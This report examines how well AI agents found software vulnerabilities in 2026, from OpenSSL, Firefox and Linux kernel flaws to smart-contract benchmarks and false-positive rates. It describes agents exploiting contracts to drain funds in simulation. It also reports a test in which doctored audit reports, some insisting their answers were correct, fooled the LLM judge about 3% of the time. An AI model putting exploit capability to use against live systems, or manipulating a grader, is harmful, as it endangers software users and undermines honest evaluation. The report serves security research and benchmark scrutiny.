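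Big Sleep's first real discovery, which Google announced in November 2024, was an exploitable memory error in SQLite. Google's researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed, according to SecurityWeek. The flaw was in an unreleased version, so no users were at risk. Google's *A summer of security* describes the next SQLite flaw that Google publicised as critical and known only to attackers, who might soon have used it. Big Sleep found this one with the help of intelligence from Google's threat analysts, but it is still a rare example of an AI-found flaw that attackers are known to have wanted. According to Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI*, Google later published a first list of 20 open-source flaws found by Big Sleep, and human experts had checked each report before Google sent it.

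### Accepted flaws in 2026

The OpenSSL library encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and security researchers have examined it for more than 25 years. On 27 January 2026 the project fixed twelve previously unknown flaws, all found by the company AISLE with an autonomous analyser. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's claim to have found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 CVE identifiers.

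AISLE sells its system, but its claims aren't the only evidence for these twelve flaws. Mraz (2026) announced them on the project's behalf in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers with finding them, along with someone outside AISLE for one flaw. Some dated from 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. HackingPassion, a personal security blog, lists one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. The high-severity flaw might have let an attacker run code. AISLE's system clearly found errors that decades of expert review had missed, but only one or two of them would have worried most users.

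The evidence on severity is stronger for Firefox. Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports produced with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 high severity, SC Media reports. Most of the reports therefore identified real bugs, but only about a fifth described a vulnerability.

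Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing system and used it with Mythos Preview to find the 271 flaws it fixed in Firefox 150 that April. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* pointed out that only three CVE records credited Claude, which suggested that many of the 271 were less serious. According to the May post that Willison quotes, Mozilla's engineers had rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla grouped flaws found in-house under shared CVE records, and three such records covered 316 flaws in that release.

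Mozilla gives a high rating to flaws that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. It judges the danger from the type of crash and generally doesn't try to build an attack, so a high rating doesn't mean that the flaw has a working exploit. Firefox also runs web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the browser, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer. Several of the twelve reports in Mozilla's public sample described ways out of the sandbox, which would help only an attacker who had already broken into it. Fuzzers rarely find flaws of this type. Two of the twelve flaws were 15 and 20 years old.

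Human researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with objects that the trusted part of the browser relied on, and Mozilla had responded by locking those objects. Mozilla's engineers saw in the logs that the models repeatedly tried the same route and failed. This pleased the engineers more than the new bugs did, because it showed that one change to a program's design can block many attacks.

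OpenAI announced in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity and had begun sending users the fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Google was searching Chrome with an agent built on its Gemini model. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a flaw that had been in the browser's code for more than 13 years. An attacker who had taken over the part of the browser that displays a page could have used the flaw to read files on the user's computer.

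Anthropic's public ledger has accepted flaws in software that runs well below the level of a browser:

- **wolfSSL (CVE-2026-5194).** wolfSSL is an encryption library that many small devices use. A device recognises a genuine server by its certificate, a kind of digital identity card. Through an error in how wolfSSL checked certificates, an attacker could forge one for any server and impersonate it. Anthropic lists the flaw as critical.
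- **FreeBSD (CVE-2026-4747).** A memory error in this operating system let someone with no account on a machine run code on it over the network. Anthropic lists it as high severity.
- **Linux (CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074).** In both cases the kernel, the core of the operating system, went on using a piece of memory after giving it up. Someone with an ordinary account could use either flaw to gain greater powers over the machine. Anthropic lists both as high severity.

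The ledger doesn't list the ages of these flaws, and its severity ratings can come from the maintainers, Claude, or a security firm that Anthropic hired. ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, warns that AI reports still commonly misjudge severity. But the exact rating matters little in these cases because the consequences are serious, as when a forged certificate defeats the purpose of an encryption library.

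OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Reproducing a flaw means triggering one that somebody has already found, so these were not new discoveries. The DARPA finalist 42-b3yond-6ug found new flaws in the kernel, some of which could have let attackers cripple devices used in critical infrastructure, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In September, Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported Google's conclusion that AI-found flaws are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. The models may be better at spotting dangerous errors, or people may aim them at the code where an error would be most dangerous.

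### Why nobody knows how many flaws remain

None of these results measures an agent's recall, the share of existing flaws it finds, because the total number of flaws is unknown. The 271 flaws Mozilla found in Firefox using Mythos Preview would be about 90% of the total if Firefox contained 300 when the search began, but less than 3% if it contained 10,000.

Two independent searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. If one search finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* flaws appear in both, the total is roughly *a × b ÷ c*. For example, if two agents find 40 and 30 flaws in a library, the estimate is 60 when 20 of the flaws appear in both searches and 600 when only 2 do.

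The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searches don't influence each other. Language models probably break both assumptions, since they learn from much the same text and tend to find the same mistakes. They will share more findings than independent searchers would, and the estimate will be too low. The duplicate reports that Linus Torvalds complained about could mean that few flaws are left in Linux, but could equally mean that many people are running similar tools and finding the same easy ones. Mozilla's breakdown of its April repairs gives a total for each search method but doesn't show how many flaws more than one method found, so nobody can use it to make even this rough estimate.

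CyberGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tests AI agents on 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main task, the agent is given the unrepaired code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one. An agent that scores well can turn a description into a working proof of concept, which is a large part of triage.

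CyberGym doesn't test whether an agent can notice that something is wrong, which is the hardest part of discovery, and it doesn't penalise false alarms. The flaws it uses were found by fuzzing, so logic errors that cause no crash are largely missing. Recent models may also have seen the public fixes in training. DARPA's final tested recall better because the systems had to find the planted flaws without a description. But most of those flaws were artificial, and the organisers supplied fuzzing targets that could reach them. The results also come from models more than a year old.

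### The 2026 rise in CVE records

Public databases recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The firm has been among the sharper critics of Anthropic's announcements, so it has little reason to exaggerate what the models do. Schneier's *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026) repeats a social-media estimate that 3% of all the critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month.

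Large software companies have seen a similar rise in their own products. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June, according to 何 (2026) in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

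The number of CVE records also depends on how organisations keep them. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, point out that vendors don't have to request records for flaws they find themselves. Mozilla used to group memory errors found in-house under one record and now publishes a separate advisory for each, because it expects the CVE rules to change. Under the new practice, the 316 flaws that shared three records in Firefox 150 would each have had their own. Mozilla's change alone can't explain a rise of more than 50,000 records in a year, but if many vendors do the same, next year's total could jump again without anyone finding more flaws.

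Duplicates work in a small way too. Anthropic's ledger lists 13 CVE records for wolfSSL, but two of them refer to the same finding.

### Whether the stock of flaws shrinks

More records mean that people are finding more flaws. Mozilla's case for defenders depends on whether fewer are left, which the records don't show. If the number left in a program is falling, repeated searches with the same effort should find fewer flaws, and serious ones should become rare.

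In 2025 Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes for Firefox in a typical month. It shipped between 60 and 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Of the April fixes, 271 were Firefox 150 fixes for flaws found with Mythos Preview, and 41 came from outside reports. Mozilla found the other 111 flaws itself, about a third of them with fuzzing and other older methods. In May its engineers wrote that they "haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs".

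Six months later Firefox 159 contained 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). The headline credits all of them to OpenAI's tools, although OpenAI counts only 81 for GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, so each one has less time to accumulate fixes, and the drop from Firefox 150 may not mean that the flaws are running out. Comparing fixes per month would be fairer, but would also need to account for changes in which models Mozilla used and how much of the browser they searched.

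The severity of the newer findings is harder to reconcile with a shrinking stock of undiscovered flaws. About two thirds of the Mythos Preview flaws were high severity. OpenAI's 81 flaws were reportedly found since April, after Mozilla had repaired the first large batch, and Mozilla rated these high severity too. If the first searches had removed most of the dangerous flaws, a later search should have found mainly trivial ones. OpenAI may have chosen to report only the serious flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber may be better at finding them. The second possibility would undermine Mozilla's hope that its tools can already find everything, because it would mean that each stronger model finds flaws that earlier ones missed.

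In November, security repairs took 27% of the engineering effort of Mozilla's Firefox team, up from about 10% a year before, according to 何. The share would rise during a large clean-up, but it would also rise if the supply of flaws were effectively endless. The figure will be more useful in a year or two, when a successful clean-up should have brought it down.

OpenSSL is a second example of why it is risky to declare a program clean. AISLE's search in late 2025 found twelve flaws across more than eight parts of the library. The oldest, according to HackingPassion, was in the code that verifies one type of digital signature. Anthropic's ledger now includes another OpenSSL flaw in code for the same type of signature (CVE-2026-45447), and lists it as critical. Unless somebody introduced this flaw after AISLE had finished, one capable AI system searched the library for months and missed a more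 serious flaw that another later found.

Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl suggests the opposite, since OSS Scanner found one serious flaw and then mostly trivial ones. Two rounds of findings from one project are weak evidence, but curl is far smaller than Firefox, so its serious flaws would plausibly run out sooner.

On present evidence, it is plausible that repeated searches can find all the serious flaws in small, stable programs, but this is unproven for large ones. A proper test would run the same model several times on the same version of a program, with the same budget, and repair the flaws it found between runs. It would then repeat this with a newer model. Mozilla could also reduce the rate at which new flaws enter Firefox. In May, its engineers planned to have agents check each change as developers submitted it. DARPA's final included tasks of this type, with 30 of the 63 planted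 flaws hidden in newly submitted changes.

Fixing a flaw in the current version of a program does not remove it from older copies. Chainguard, which sells maintained versions of open-source software, has collected more than 40,000 findings from over 500 projects since June. In *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026), the company says that a large share affect only old versions that people still run. Maintainers had sometimes removed these flaws years earlier without requesting a CVE record, and they usually won't fix the old versions. The current code may keep getting safer while attackers using AI agents find many flaws to exploit in the copies that hospitals and power companies have installed.

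## How well agents audit smart contracts

An agent's recall is easier to measure on smart contracts than on Firefox, because audit contests publish the flaws their reviewers found. A researcher can run an agent on the same code and count how many of those flaws it reports. Because the reviewers may have missed some flaws too, this measures recall only against what people found. In tests during 2026, the best agents found from under 40% to about 80% of the known flaws. The range is wide partly because models improved quickly during the year, and partly because some tests use flaws that may have appeared in the models' training data.

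### EVMbench

Much of the later work builds on or responds to EVMbench, which OpenAI, Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released in February 2026. Its first version had 120 flaws from 40 audits. Most came from contests on Code4rena, and several from the audit of the Tempo payments blockchain. All 120 flaws were rated high severity, meaning users could lose money through them. The agents work in sealed containers without internet access, so they can't look up the published audits.

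In detect mode, an agent reads a project's code and writes one audit report. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) explains how the report is scored. A second language model receives the whole report and a description of one known flaw, then decides whether the report contains that flaw. A finding counts only if it identifies the same underlying error as the known flaw, in the same part of the code, and the same repair would fix both. The model repeats this for every known flaw, and the score is the share found. A second score adds up the contest rewards attached to the flaws found.

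In patch mode, the agent edits the code. The contract must still pass its original tests, and an attack that used to work must fail. In exploit mode, the agent faces contracts running on a private blockchain and tries to drain their funds. A program replays the agent's transactions and checks the balances, with partial credit for a partial theft. Patch and exploit modes use fewer flaws, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported the best scores at release:

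| Mode | Flaws | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

The exploit score had risen fast. OpenAI gives 33.3% for GPT-5, a model about six months older, and Paradigm's *EVMbench* (2026) reports that the best models scored less than 20% when the project began.

### Why its creators called discovery the bottleneck

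Agents did better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, even though an attacker normally has to find a flaw first. Part of the gap arises because the exploit tests covered 24 selected flaws, while the detection tests covered all 120. OpenAI adds that exploit mode has an explicit goal, and an agent can keep trying until it has drained the funds. In detect mode, the agent gets no signal that it has finished, and some agents stopped after finding one flaw.

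Peng and colleagues report better evidence from tests with hints. When the EVMbench team told GPT-5.2 which mechanism was broken, it repaired 90.2% of the flaws in patch mode. In exploit mode, the same kind of hint raised its score from 62.5% to 76.4%, and further hints about the grading raised it to 95.8%. The team concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

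EVMbench tests agents on a private blockchain that is much simpler than a real one. It starts without the markets and balances that surround a real contract, and it sometimes uses mock contracts in place of real ones. It also leaves out attacks that depend on precise timing. Agents that can exploit a flaw there once they know where it is may still struggle on a live blockchain, where the attack may have to pass through several other protocols.

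### OpenZeppelin's objections

Two weeks after EVMbench's release, OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review that welcomed the benchmark but criticised its data. Most of the vulnerabilities in it came from public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin gives the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6 as May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 as August 2025, so both models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. Blocking internet access during the test doesn't remove what a model has learned. EVMbench's files contain a marker that lets developers exclude them from future training data, but the original contest reports have been public for much longer.

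OpenZeppelin's researchers then checked some of the flaws dated after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have memorised. They judged that four of these, all listed as high severity in Tempo's code, cannot be exploited. Two would require a number to fall below zero and wrap round to a huge one, but the contract's programming language stops the transaction instead. Another would require someone to reuse a signed payment on a different network, but the signature already names the network it is for.

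An agent loses a mark for correctly omitting an invalid flaw and gains one for reporting it. Four such flaws are worth 3.3 percentage points, which can easily change the order of a ranking but won't make a weak auditor look strong. Peng and colleagues later ran 26 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on the benchmark, and ten scored between 31 and 35 out of 120.

OpenAI's announcement now gives the size of the set as 117 flaws and the best exploit score as 71.0%, without explaining either change. The team may have dropped flaws that it rechecked and found invalid, possibly because of OpenZeppelin's review, although OpenZeppelin disputed four flaws and the set shrank by three. Several later studies kept using the original 120 flaws, so their scores can differ from OpenAI's current ones by a couple of points for this reason alone.

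OpenZeppelin mentions in its review that it is working on its own AI security tools. But anyone can check the review's four objections by reading the Tempo contracts, without having to trust the firm.

### BlockSec's retest

Peng and colleagues from Zhejiang University and BlockSec tested whether EVMbench's results would hold with other scaffolds and on newer flaws. Between 28 February and 8 March 2026, they ran 26 combinations of model and scaffold, using Claude, GPT, Gemini and GLM models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

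On the original 120 flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 again came first in detection, with 47.5%, but most of the other rankings changed. GPT-5.3-Codex had led exploit mode with 72.2%, but here its best result was 49.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 61.1%. That the same model scored more than 20 points lower on the same tasks suggests that these scores depend heavily on test conditions. Peng and colleagues mostly ran each combination once, imposed time limits, and reached the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which might not always serve exactly the model it advertises.

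To test the scaffold's effect, the team ran the same model, with the same settings, in its maker's own scaffold and in OpenCode. OpenCode did better in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 points. GPT-5.3-Codex at its high reasoning setting rose from joint 21st place to joint 11th from the change of scaffold alone. The team concluded that EVMbench, which generally tested each model only in its maker's scaffold, had attributed differences to the models that may come from their scaffolds. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because if the scaffold made no difference, OpenCode would still win at least five of six comparisons about one time in nine. More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% in exploit mode at its lowest reasoning effort and 29.2% at its highest.

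Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5, the model that EVMbench uses as a judge, on doctored reports. Some described the wrong flaw, and others included text insisting that the answers were correct. GPT-5 wrongly accepted about 3% of these reports, and it never rejected a correct finding that had only been reworded.

Agents did well on missing permission checks and simple arithmetic errors, and badly on subtle rounding errors and logic specific to one protocol. All 26 combinations found the flaw in one project where the error followed a well-known pattern. None found either of the two flaws in a project called Sequence, and Claude Opus 4.6 listed one of the affected components as secure. For a developer about to launch, a false assurance is worse than no report, because it gives them a reason to stop looking.

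### Twenty-two later attacks

For a test free of contamination, the team collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026. In each, an attacker stole money through a single logic flaw in a deployed contract.

Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of its 20 graded incidents (65%), and GPT-5.3-Codex found it in 13 of 22. Six of the flaws were found by all or nearly all of the eight agents tested, and four others were found by none.

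These results weaken the contamination objection a little. If the leading model had relied mainly on memory on EVMbench, it should have scored lower on incidents it could not have read about, but its score rose from 47.5% to 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score did fall, from 37.5% to 30%. The two sets also differ in other ways, since each incident contains only one flaw, which a thief had already exploited. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorisation.

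Five agents then tried to carry out the attacks. Each agent received a copy of the blockchain as it stood one block before the real theft, and had six hours per incident to complete a profitable attack. None succeeded in any of the 110 attempts. The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others couldn't link the loans, approvals and trades that an attack required.

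The team considers that this contradicts EVMbench's conclusion about discovery. The result does at least show that finding a flaw was often not enough, because the leading agent could identify well over half of these flaws but exploited none. But the agents received no hints in exploit mode, so a failed exploit could mean that the agent didn't find the flaw or that it couldn't use it. Running the same incidents with the flaw pointed out would settle the question.

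The zero success rate is also less precise than 110 failures suggest, because all five agents attempted the same 22 incidents. An agent able to exploit one in eight such incidents would still fail all 22 about 5% of the time. The test covered five models from early 2026 in general-purpose scaffolds, and under its conditions GPT-5.3-Codex fell well short of its published score even on the easier tasks. The result is good evidence that EVMbench's 72% overstated what those agents could do to a live protocol. It is much weaker evidence about specialised scaffolds or newer models, and Xiao and colleagues had already seen agents exploit real contracts in simulation.

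### CyberChainBench

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of deployed contracts, followed in June. It covers 541 thefts from 2020 to 2026. The thieves took $1.1 billion in total, with a median of $49,000 per theft. An agent starts with a contract's address, as an outsider would, and fetches the code itself. About a fifth of the contracts have no public source code, so for those the agent has to work from a rough reconstruction based on the bytecode.

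No language model grades the answers. In detect mode, the agent must name the function that needs repair and choose one of five types of flaw. This is stricter than EVMbench, where an agent can describe many suspected flaws at length. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored highest, at 37.5%, and named the right function in about half the cases.

In exploit mode, the agent is told which function is flawed and the type of flaw, and it is scored on the share of the original thief's profit that it obtains on a copy of the blockchain. GPT-5.5 again led, with 43.7% over 200 cases. With this much help, a model can build many working attacks against real contracts in their on-chain setting, which Peng and colleagues' agents never managed without it. This is consistent with the view that finding flaws is the main obstacle, although the use of newer models could also explain the difference.

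Contamination could also explain some of the difference. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of reconstructed attacks, and many are years old, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. Huang and colleagues record the date of each attack so that evaluators can separate old cases from new ones, but the headline scores combine them. Oddly, GPT-5.5 did better on exploits of medium difficulty (50.5%) than on easy ones (39.8%). Famous attacks with many published accounts might explain this, or the difficulty labels, which another language model assigned, might be inaccurate.

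Patching was the hardest task. The researchers could test it on only 94 contracts, mainly because developers can't replace the code of most others. A patch had to stop the original attack and still let earlier legitimate transactions through, since a contract that blocks every transaction also locks up its users' money. Huang and colleagues give GPT-5.5's 23.4% as the best score, though their detailed results include 24.5% for an older GPT model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but kept the contract usable in only 1.1%.

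### Newer models and written audit instructions

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) reports the newest EVMbench detection scores for general-purpose models. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent can open when it seems relevant to a task. The researchers collected 83 skills for auditing smart contracts, which are typically about 120 lines long and contain checklists, warning signs and report templates. They ran agents on the original 120 flaws with and without access to these skills, and agents with access chose whether to open any.

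| Model and scaffold | Without skills | With skills | Audits in which the agent opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 65.8% | 80.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 51.7% | 53.3% | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Antigravity | 39.2% | 41.7% | 13 of 40 |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 30.0% | 34.2% | 3 of 40 |

GPT-5.5 found 18 more flaws with the skills than without them, and the contest rewards attached to its findings rose from about $108,000 to $155,000. It also finished slightly faster and at lower cost. Claude Opus 4.8 found two more flaws when it had access to the skills, but it never opened any of them. Its gain must therefore have come from chance or from the list of skill titles that every agent could see, so the other small gains in the table are weak evidence that opening the skills helps.

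Many of an agent's apparent limits may come from what its users tell it rather than from a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 was already capable of finding those 18 flaws and needed only some general advice that people had posted online as "skills". Weaker models did not benefit from the same advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely opened a skill and scored slightly lower when the collection was available. The skills cover classic errors thoroughly, but their advice on flaws specific to particular kinds of financial protocol is patchy, and agents are weak on those flaws too.

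Gao and colleagues found a smaller scaffold effect than Peng and colleagues did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored between 26.7% and 28.3% in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, a difference of two flaws. General coding scaffolds may be too similar for the choice among them to matter much, while software built specifically for auditing might still improve results considerably.

Some of the rise from 45.6% in February to 65.8% for a model released in April may come from contamination. Each new model has a later knowledge cutoff, and even the last of EVMbench's contests had been public for months when GPT-5.5 came out. A fixed public benchmark becomes less trustworthy with each new generation of models, so EVMbench's scores are now best used to compare agents built on the same model.

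### Why a recall-only score rewards over-reporting

Scoring an agent only on recall encourages it to report flaws it is unsure about. Suppose an agent is unsure about 50 parts of a contract. If it reports all 50, the judge gives it credit for each known flaw among them and ignores the rest, but whoever checks the report has more work to do. If it reports only the five it is most sure of, its score may fall and cannot rise. *The Deception Delta* (2026) cites an early test in which GPT-4 and Claude identified about 40% of the flaws in 52 contracts that thieves had attacked, but with precision below 5%. A recall score would not have reflected that low precision.

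Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) reports how AuditAgent, an auditing agent the company sells, performed on EVMbench's 40 projects. AuditAgent first produced 3,230 findings, about 81 per project, and found 74% of the known flaws. A second stage checked each finding and discarded three quarters of them, which left about 20 per project and lowered recall to 67%. Most auditors would much rather have the shorter list, but the longer one scores seven points higher on EVMbench.

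Nethermind compares AuditAgent's 67% with 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38% for GPT-5.2. However, Nethermind was testing its own product, and three of the 40 projects were already in its internal benchmark, so its engineers may have tuned AuditAgent on them. AuditAgent also no longer leads plain models, since GPT-5.5 scored almost the same without specialised software a few weeks later in Gao and colleagues' study.

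EVMbench can't be used to measure true precision, because it lists only selected high-severity flaws from each audit. A finding that matches none of them may be a false positive, a real but less serious flaw, or a serious one that every human reviewer missed. Gao and colleagues found that 28.8% of GPT-5.5's findings and 20.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's matched a listed flaw, but the true precision is probably higher. Another benchmark, SCABench, reduces this problem by including every finding from each contest, but a new discovery still counts as an error.

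### Agents compared with human auditors

Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes an attempt by Dedaub, an audit firm, to find out how agents compare with experienced audit teams on the same code, which none of the tests so far shows. Dedaub had agents audit the code from eight audits that its staff had completed before they used AI in their work. The agents did not see the reports. Teams of two to four people had spent 4 to 30 working days on each audit and had found 61 flaws of critical, high or medium severity in total. The agents ranged from a top model with a one-line request to elaborate pipelines that try to prove each flaw before reporting it. Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again in the autumn, with models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

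Six of the audits covered contracts in Solidity, the main language on Ethereum. On these, the median agent found 45% of the serious flaws that human auditors had found, up from 23% in June. The best specialised agent found 60%, against 45% for a plain model, a smaller gap than before. Dedaub's heaviest pipeline scored highest but cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single request to a plain model. In the autumn, the pipeline had covered only four of the six audits.

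Across the eight audits, the agents together found 32 of the 61 flaws. They caught 17 of the 22 rated critical or high, but only 15 of the 39 rated medium. The flaws they missed tended to involve a project's accounting or business rules. Agents failed on similar flaws in Peng and colleagues' tests.

The agents also found 16 serious flaws that Dedaub's auditors had missed, two of them high severity and none critical. That brings the total to 77 known serious flaws, of which the auditors had found 79% and the agents 62%. The comparison favors the agents, because it combines the findings of every agent tested but includes only one audit team per project. Still, the auditors and the agents missed different flaws, which is a good reason to use both. The auditors found 61 flaws and the agents 48, with 32 found by both. From these figures, the fish-counting method gives a rough estimate of 92 serious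 flaws in total, so both groups may have missed about 15. Like most such estimates, this one is probably too low.

Dedaub sells audits, so it benefits from Mansouri's conclusion that agents can't yet audit a contract on their own. But the firm also published 16 flaws that its own staff missed, which is against its interest and makes the results more believable. The test was small, however, and each agent ran only once. Since the audits were old, the models could also have seen the code or its fixes in training. A live contest in which people and agents search new code against the same deadline would avoid that problem.

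Mansouri distinguishes an audit from a bug bounty. A bounty hunter needs one serious flaw in any project, and agents are already good at this. An auditor has to find as many flaws as possible in one project and then judge whether it is safe to launch. An agent that finds half the flaws is therefore much more useful to a thief choosing among thousands of contracts than to a developer with only one. Aráoz's warning about DeFi is based on the same asymmetry.

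Paradigm expects agents to carry out a growing share of audits. At some firms they already do part of the work, including tasks that detection scores don't measure, such as building tools for the auditors. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a new system for running blockchain programs and proving mathematically that they ran correctly. Miden has its own programming language, and almost no tools existed for analysing it. Over six months, agents built a static analyser, a decompiler that turns low-level code back into a readable form, and a formal model of the system. With these tools the auditors found real flaws, including one that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The formal model also produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library behave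 correctly. The review had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of the flaws the auditors would have found without the agents' tools.

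## How many reported flaws are false

On 5 November 2026, OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, sent the curl project 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. The scanner's error rate was 2% if only the completely wrong finding counts as false, 9% if everything that wasn't a bug counts, and 89% if everything that wasn't a vulnerability counts.

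Figures for "false positives" also depend on what is counted and at what stage. A company may mean the share of false findings among a model's raw candidates, or among those left after a person or another agent has checked them. A maintainer usually means the share of reports that the project didn't accept. Researchers who test code analysers use "false-positive rate" for the share of harmless code that a tool flags, which can be tiny even when most of the tool's findings are false.

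### How a small error rate produces mostly false findings

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code), and 20 of them contain a vulnerability. An agent examines every function. Its recall is 80%, so it reports 16 of the 20 flawed functions. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,980 sound ones, which adds about 100 false findings. Only 16 of its roughly 116 findings are real, a precision of 14%. Precision is this low despite the 1% error rate because there are 499 sound functions for every flawed one.

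Now suppose that somebody checks each finding, and that the check keeps 90% of the real ones and rejects 98% of the false ones.

| | Real findings | False findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 16 | about 100 | 14% | 80% |
| After the check | about 14 | about 2 | 88% | 72% |

A company could truthfully publish this agent's precision from either before or after its findings are checked. Maintainers who receive the shorter, checked list will think the tool is good, while whoever does the checking spends most of the day on findings that turn out to be false. The check also rejects one or two real flaws, which nobody is likely to notice because people rarely revisit rejected findings.

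Precision depends on the software as well as the agent. If only two of the 10,000 functions were flawed, the same agent would produce about 100 false findings and fewer than two real ones. Its precision would be under 2% before the check and about 42% after it. An agent will therefore have lower precision on a heavily reviewed project such as curl than on a neglected one, and its precision will drop further after the maintainers fix the flaws it found.

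### What Anthropic's ledger counts as valid

Anthropic's public ledger is the largest record of AI findings that shows more than one stage of checking. These were its totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after the review | 1,862 |
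| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced, before triage. Six firms engaged by Anthropic reproduce each finding they receive, decide whether it is real and rate its severity. Claude has probably done part of the checking itself, because candidates include crashes, which it can only have produced by running something. This may help explain a precision of 94%, which would be very surprising for untested suspicions about code.

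Anthropic also defines "valid" generously, including bugs that somebody else had already reported and those that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. A bug may go unfixed because the affected code is hard to reach, or because it falls outside the project's threat model, its statement of which attacks it tries to withstand. Anthropic counts these bugs as valid because it learns the firms' verdicts first and the maintainers' only later, if at all. It warns that the firms can accept false reports or reject real ones, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

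The 94.2% therefore mostly measures how often Claude found a real problem in the code. The equivalent figure for curl is 41 of 45 findings, or 91%, which makes Anthropic's rate believable. Yet only 11% of the same findings were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's rate, citing early verdicts in which curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic's rate and curl's verdicts can both be right, because the firms and the maintainers were answering different questions. VulnCheck still has a point about presentation, since most readers would assume that a project's maintainers would recognise a "confirmed valid" vulnerability as a vulnerability.

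The ledger does not give the share of reports that maintainers accept. It lists 3,635 reports as acknowledged, which means only that the maintainer responded.

#### The findings nobody has reviewed

The firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the candidates, so the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if every one is real. The true share is surely nearer the top of that range, but applying the 94.2% to the rest assumes that the reviewed findings are typical. They may not be, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity instead of picking at random. Such findings might be easier to confirm than the others because their effects are more obvious, or harder because some of them are exaggerated.

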